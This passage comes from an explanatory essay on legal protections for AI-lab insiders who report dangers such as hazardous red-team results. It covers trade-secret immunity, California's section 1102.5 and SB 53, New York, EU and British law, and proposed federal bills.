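A *trade secret* is information that is valuable because its owner keeps it secret. Test results and the design of a safety filter could both count. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets people share such secrets in a few situations without liability under federal or state trade-secret law. They can tell a government official or a lawyer in confidence if they do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law", according to the US Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. They can also include the secret in a court document that the public can't see.

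Like encrypting a report to a named receiver, this immunity allows information to reach investigators without reaching a competitor. Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, explains in *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017) that Congress chose officials and lawyers to receive these reports because they have their own duties to keep secrets. The immunity covers hired red-teamers as well as employees, and a company that fails to mention it in a confidentiality contract may lose the right to extra damages and legal fees if it sues.

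The immunity doesn't cover reporting a danger that the insider believes to be lawful. It also doesn't cover disclosures to METR, an expert at Third Opinion or a newspaper, unless the recipient is acting as the insider's lawyer. Arnold & Porter's *Whistleblowing and the Media* (2025) describes a UL employee who gave confidential documents to *The New York Times*. UL fired him and sued him for taking trade secrets and breaking his contract.

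Courts have disagreed about how much the immunity helps at the start of a lawsuit. Timothy Loftus, a director at the insurer Unum, took boxes of documents from the office in 2016 and gave documents to his lawyer. Unum sued. The judge ordered Loftus and his lawyer to hand the documents over to the court and destroy any copies, and let the case continue because nobody had yet established what Loftus had taken or whether he had another use for it. Menell thinks this was a serious mistake, because Congress meant to spare whistleblowers the cost of defending such a case.

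Michael Pircio, who worked for a firm that advised the energy company FirstEnergy, did better than Loftus. After a bribery scandal broke, he allegedly downloaded 57 of FirstEnergy's files, and his lawyer passed them to the SEC. In *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021), an Ohio judge threw out the trade-secret claims at an early stage. Unlike the judge in Loftus's case, this judge had a clear record of who had received the files. The companies had attached to their own complaint a letter from Pircio's lawyer, which said that Pircio had shared the documents only with his lawyer and, through him, with officials.

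The Ohio judge also said that the immunity doesn't extend to the federal law against hacking. The hacking claim against Pircio failed because he had misused access he already had and had not broken in. An engineer who borrowed a colleague's password to get the test file would be in a much weaker position. Pircio's employer could still pursue part of its contract claim, which the judge limited largely because the contract mentioned the immunity.

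An anonymous report can qualify, since the Act doesn't require the sender to give a name. But an engineer who wanted to rely on the immunity in court would first have to admit sending the report.

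## What does the law offer if the reporter is identified?

Laws against retaliation let a reporter whose employer has identified them seek compensation or their job back, sometimes years later. Like trade-secret immunity, these laws can't keep the reporter anonymous. How well they protect the reporter depends on where the reporter works, who employs them, and whether the danger they reported also involved breaking a law.

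### California's two laws

Most leading AI companies have their headquarters in California, where section 1102.5 of the Labor Code bans employers from punishing an employee who reports what they reasonably believe is lawbreaking. The law protects reports to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate, but not to a newspaper. If the employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An employee who wins can recover damages and legal fees.

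California also has a law, SB 497, under which courts presume that a punishment within 90 days of a protected report is retaliation, though the employer can try to prove otherwise (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*).

According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the main gap in section 1102.5 is that it doesn't cover dangers that break no law. SB 53, the AI law that requires companies to run an anonymous internal channel, fills part of this gap. Its protections took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). They protect employees responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a lawful danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. But the danger must still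 meet the law's catastrophic threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

That threshold could exclude the engineer with the cyberattack results. The engineer's story is based on a hypothetical case from Bullock and Arnold, in which the attacks would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage, less than a tenth of what SB 53 requires. The engineer could argue that an attack on a power grid or a hospital might also kill more than 50 people. They would need only reasonable cause to believe this, but a judge would have to agree that their cause was reasonable.

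SB 53 may help more through the new rules it imposes on companies. Large developers must follow their own published safety frameworks and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks. The Institute for Law & AI points out that breaking these rules violates California law, so section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports it, including an accountant or a cook. If the company's framework promised a test and managers skipped it, the engineer could report that without having to prove how many people the model might kill.

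SB 53 gives contractors much less protection than employees. The San Francisco Public Press article that called the law's protections an illusion says early drafts covered contractors, board members and corporate officers, and that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that the law lacks a proper time limit for claims and a proper set of remedies. The complaint about remedies is partly overstated, because an employee can ask a court for an injunction, as the California Workplace Law Blog notes, and can recover legal fees. The engineer, who tests models for a living, is probably a covered employee, so "illusion" is too strong in that case, but it fairly describes the protections for a red-teamer on contract.

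SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. A company therefore can't get a copy of the engineer's report just by filing a records request.

### New York

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the danger involves no violation of law. The danger doesn't have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. The law also covers former employees and individual contractors. A court can order reinstatement, back pay and, for malicious retaliation, punitive damages.

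A worker must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, and this is the condition most likely to trouble an anonymous reporter. Exceptions apply, for example, when the danger is serious and imminent or when the worker reasonably expects the employer to destroy evidence. Without an exception, an engineer would have to raise the problem inside the company first, and would be an obvious suspect when a regulator called. An anonymous message to the company's tip line might satisfy the rule, but the engineer would later have to prove that they had sent it.

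New York and Illinois are exceptions among states that mostly protect only reports of lawbreaking. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes New York as the exception, but LawAI notes that Illinois protects any employee who reports a substantial and specific danger in good faith.

### The EU and Britain

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through their work, including contractors, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and people who work for a company's suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives whom an employer might punish in the reporter's place. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to breaches of that Act and, under the Act's timetable, has applied since 2 August 2026.

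A reporter can go to the company or straight to an authority. They can go public if neither has acted in time, if the danger to the public is imminent, or if an authority is unlikely to deal with the problem. Someone who reports anonymously and is later identified has the same protection as someone who gave their name. If a reporter shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the court must presume the two are connected, and the employer must justify what it did.

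The directive covers breaches of EU law, so a danger that breaks no EU law falls outside it. But the AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a dangerous test result could be a breach. A bigger obstacle is that each EU country enforces the directive through its own employment law, which may be little help to an engineer fired in San Francisco.

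British law protects workers who report a danger if they reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is at risk and that reporting it is in the public interest. As in New York, the danger doesn't have to be illegal or catastrophic. The law protects reports to the employer, a lawyer or an official regulator for the subject, but protects reports to a newspaper only under stricter conditions. Britain has no dedicated AI regulator, so an insider at Google DeepMind would have to find another regulator whose duties cover the problem.

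Britain sets no upper limit on compensation for a dismissed whistleblower. A tribunal can also order the employer to keep paying the whistleblower until the case ends, but the whistleblower must apply within seven days of losing the job. The law covers agency staff and some contractors, but not everyone who is genuinely self-employed.

The table shows whom each law would protect from retaliation by the AI company itself. An outside tester here means someone who works for an independent organisation such as METR.

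| Law | Contractors | Outside testers | Dangers that break no law |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | No | No | No |
| California, SB 53 | No | No | Only catastrophic ones |
| New York, section 740 | Individuals | Probably not | Yes |
| EU directive and AI Act | Yes | Probably | No |
| British law | Some | Probably not | Yes, if they threaten health or safety |

### When a contract forbids talking

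American courts generally let adults sign away their right to speak. LawAI concludes that AI companies can therefore use confidentiality agreements to prevent most kinds of whistleblowing in most places, unless a law makes an exception. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce an agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but few people want to test this against a company with a large legal team.

California makes two such exceptions. Employers can't adopt rules that stop staff from reporting lawbreaking to the government, and SB 53 bans contracts that would stop employees it covers from giving the warnings it protects. In securities law, Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede people from contacting the SEC about a possible violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. After the 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, lawyers for current and former staff told the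 SEC that the agreements broke SEC rules. The SEC has since given less priority to enforcing Rule 21F-17, according to *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a guide for employers by the law firm Debevoise.

In Britain, a contract can't stop a worker from making a report that the whistleblowing law protects. The clause that Google DeepMind's London staff protested therefore couldn't lawfully stop a researcher from telling the right regulator that a model endangers people. It might still apply to criticism of a military contract, because disagreeing with an employer's choice of customers isn't in itself a protected report.

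### Senator Grassley's bill

No federal law protects private-sector staff who warn about AI dangers in general. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 may protect staff at listed companies if their report involves securities fraud. Gitau and colleagues recount that the Labor Department at first read the law so narrowly that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases were dismissed, many because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress and the Supreme Court later widened the law.

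In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors throughout the country. They could report three things:

- a breach of federal law connected with AI
- a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security

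A worker could tell a regulator, the police, Congress or a suitable person inside the company. The Labor Department would hear complaints first, and a worker who had no final decision after 180 days could go to court and ask for a jury. A worker who won would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that included legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into private arbitration first.

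This would probably cover the engineer without a need to count deaths. But Gitau and colleagues recommend deleting the words "failure to appropriately respond", which they say no other federal whistleblower law contains. Under that wording, the engineer would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. A company that had added a weak filter could argue that it had responded.

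Double pay may also do little more than replace what an employee lost. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, of which 44–57% is equity. The bill doesn't mention equity, and courts disagree about whether shares that an employee has not yet earned count as lost pay. If a court counted only salary, double a year's salary would be between $479,000 and $624,000, roughly the engineer's total pay for that year. The bill doesn't mention immigration either, so staff whose visas depend on their employer could have to leave the country before they win their case.

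The bill would leave many outside testers unprotected, because it defines an employer as someone who pays the reporter for their work, and many evaluators work for organisations that the lab does not pay. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone with written permission to use a company's unreleased model. The bill would also do little for an employee in Tomek Korbak's position, because private evaluators such as METR are not on its list of people to whom staff can report.

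### The defence bill and the Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the protections their best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as must-pass.

By mid-October, the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's version had still passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The final text, U.S. Congress' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. It is unconfirmed whether that text still includes the amendment, so insiders should not assume they have this protection.

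The other proposal is the Great American AI Act, a draft for comment announced on 4 June in Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes remedies much like those in Grassley's bill, for contractors as well as employees. But the summary mentions only reports of violations of federal AI law, so someone who warned of a danger that broke no such law would probably not qualify for these remedies.

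The draft could even reduce protection in California. For three years it would override state laws specifically about AI model development. Section 1102.5 would remain in force because it applies to every industry, but SB 53 might be overridden. The draft would replace some of SB 53's duties with federal ones, including a duty to follow a published safety framework. An engineer could still report a breach of those federal duties, but could lose the right to report a catastrophic danger that broke no rule.

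### Proving that the employer knew

A company rarely admits that it dismissed someone for reporting. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said the reason was sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. But she had objected openly, so OpenAI could hardly claim it didn't know about her objection.

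Reporting anonymously can make retaliation harder to prove. Grassley's bill would use the procedure that already applies to airline workers, under which a complaint must show that the employer knew or suspected that the worker had made a protected report. Suppose the engineer reports through Tor, and the company secretly searches its access logs, settles on the engineer as the source, and dismisses them, citing poor performance. The company can then claim it had no idea who the source was. The best evidence against that claim is the record of its own search, which the engineer may see only if the case gets far enough for a court to order the company to hand it over.

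The claim is harder to prove the better the engineer hid their identity. Suppose, using invented numbers, a company picks one suspect at random from everyone who could have written the report and has a 50% chance of dismissing that person. Over the same months, it dismisses 3% of the others for ordinary reasons.

| People who could have written the report | Chance that the company dismisses the engineer for reporting | If it dismisses the engineer, chance that the report was the reason |
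|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 8% | 77% |
| 200 | 0.25% | 8% |

A court usually asks whether retaliation is more likely than not. On these figures alone, the engineer would win in the group of six and lose in the group of 200. Hiding among 200 people is still much safer because the company is far less likely to pick the engineer, though the law will probably not help if it does.

A company can also keep the reporter's name from the manager who makes the decision. Debevoise advises investigators who know a whistleblower's identity not to share it, partly to limit the risk of retaliation. This is sensible, but it also lets the manager truthfully deny knowing who made the report. In *Royal Mail Group v Jhuti* (2019), the UK Supreme Court considered a case in which the manager had been deceived. Kamaljeet Jhuti's boss responded to her report by inventing a case that she was bad at her job, and a second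 manager believed it and dismissed her. The court ruled that the real reason for the dismissal was the one her boss had hidden, which was her report. However, Jhuti had reported to that boss under her own name, so he clearly knew who had made the report.

### Protecting people whom the employer suspects

California law already covers part of this problem, because Section 1102.5 also bans retaliation based on an employer's belief that an employee has reported something or may do so. The engineer's five teammates may need this protection as much as the engineer does, since the company could easily suspect the wrong person. Grassley's bill bans retaliation "because of any lawful act done by the covered individual", so a colleague who did nothing might have no claim if the company mistakenly dismissed them for the engineer's report.

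If a regulator issued stamped receipts like NASA's, the engineer's lawyer could keep one sealed until the engineer needed to prove they had filed the report. The receipt would also stop a teammate who was dismissed for something else from claiming the report as their own. It wouldn't show what the company knew, so it would work best alongside a rule like California's.

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to copy California's 90-day presumption. Their version starts the 90 days when the person reports, which works for someone who complains openly to a manager. But a company might take four months to identify an anonymous source, then dismiss them after the presumption had expired. Starting the 90 days when the company first suspected the person would fix this, although the engineer would again need evidence of when that was.

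They also propose letting courts stop retaliation while a case continues, and fining companies up to 1% of their worldwide revenue for each violation. A company with $5 billion in revenue could be fined up to $50 million per violation, whereas two years' salary for one engineer would be a negligible expense.

Lawmakers could avoid the question of motive by making it illegal to try to identify an anonymous reporter. The search would be an offence even if it failed, and the company's computers would hold a record of it. British regulators fined Jes Staley over his search at Barclays for whoever wrote an anonymous letter, although he never found the person. An AI company would object that it needs to search the same logs to catch spies, so the ban would have to allow searches for stolen model weights while forbidding searches for someone who had written to a regulator.

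Without such rules, an engineer who thinks the company is close to identifying them may do better to give up anonymity. A lawyer can write to the company saying that the engineer has made a protected report. The company then can't deny knowing about the report, and it takes a greater legal risk if it dismisses the engineer. The letter doesn't help if the engineer has already been dismissed, and the engineer can't regain anonymity once it is sent.

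### Leaks and false claims

People could also misuse stronger protection. LawAI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring someone with access to them. Such a law could also protect someone who published details that helped criminals or foreign governments reproduce a dangerous capability. Bullock and Arnold also worry that disgruntled staff could pass on secrets, but they think Grassley's bill handles this sensibly because it protects reports about dangers only if they go to officials or people inside the company.

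Gitau and colleagues would protect insiders who go public in three situations: when earlier reports have failed, when the danger is serious and imminent, or when the insider reasonably believes that reporting privately would be futile or would lead to retaliation or concealment. The protection would not cover classified information. But a jailbreak an engineer finds at a private company is usually not classified, so the proposal could protect someone who published a working attack. Lawmakers could fix this by protecting public statements that a danger exists but not instructions for reproducing it.

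An employee who expects to lose their job might also file a weak report to gain 90 days of protection. The employer could rebut the presumption with records showing that it decided on the dismissal before the report arrived. These laws also generally require the reporter to have reasonable grounds for what they say, which protects an engineer who honestly misreads a test but not one who invents a result. The EU directive also requires member states to penalise people who knowingly make false reports, though the authorities would have to identify an anonymous reporter before punishing them.
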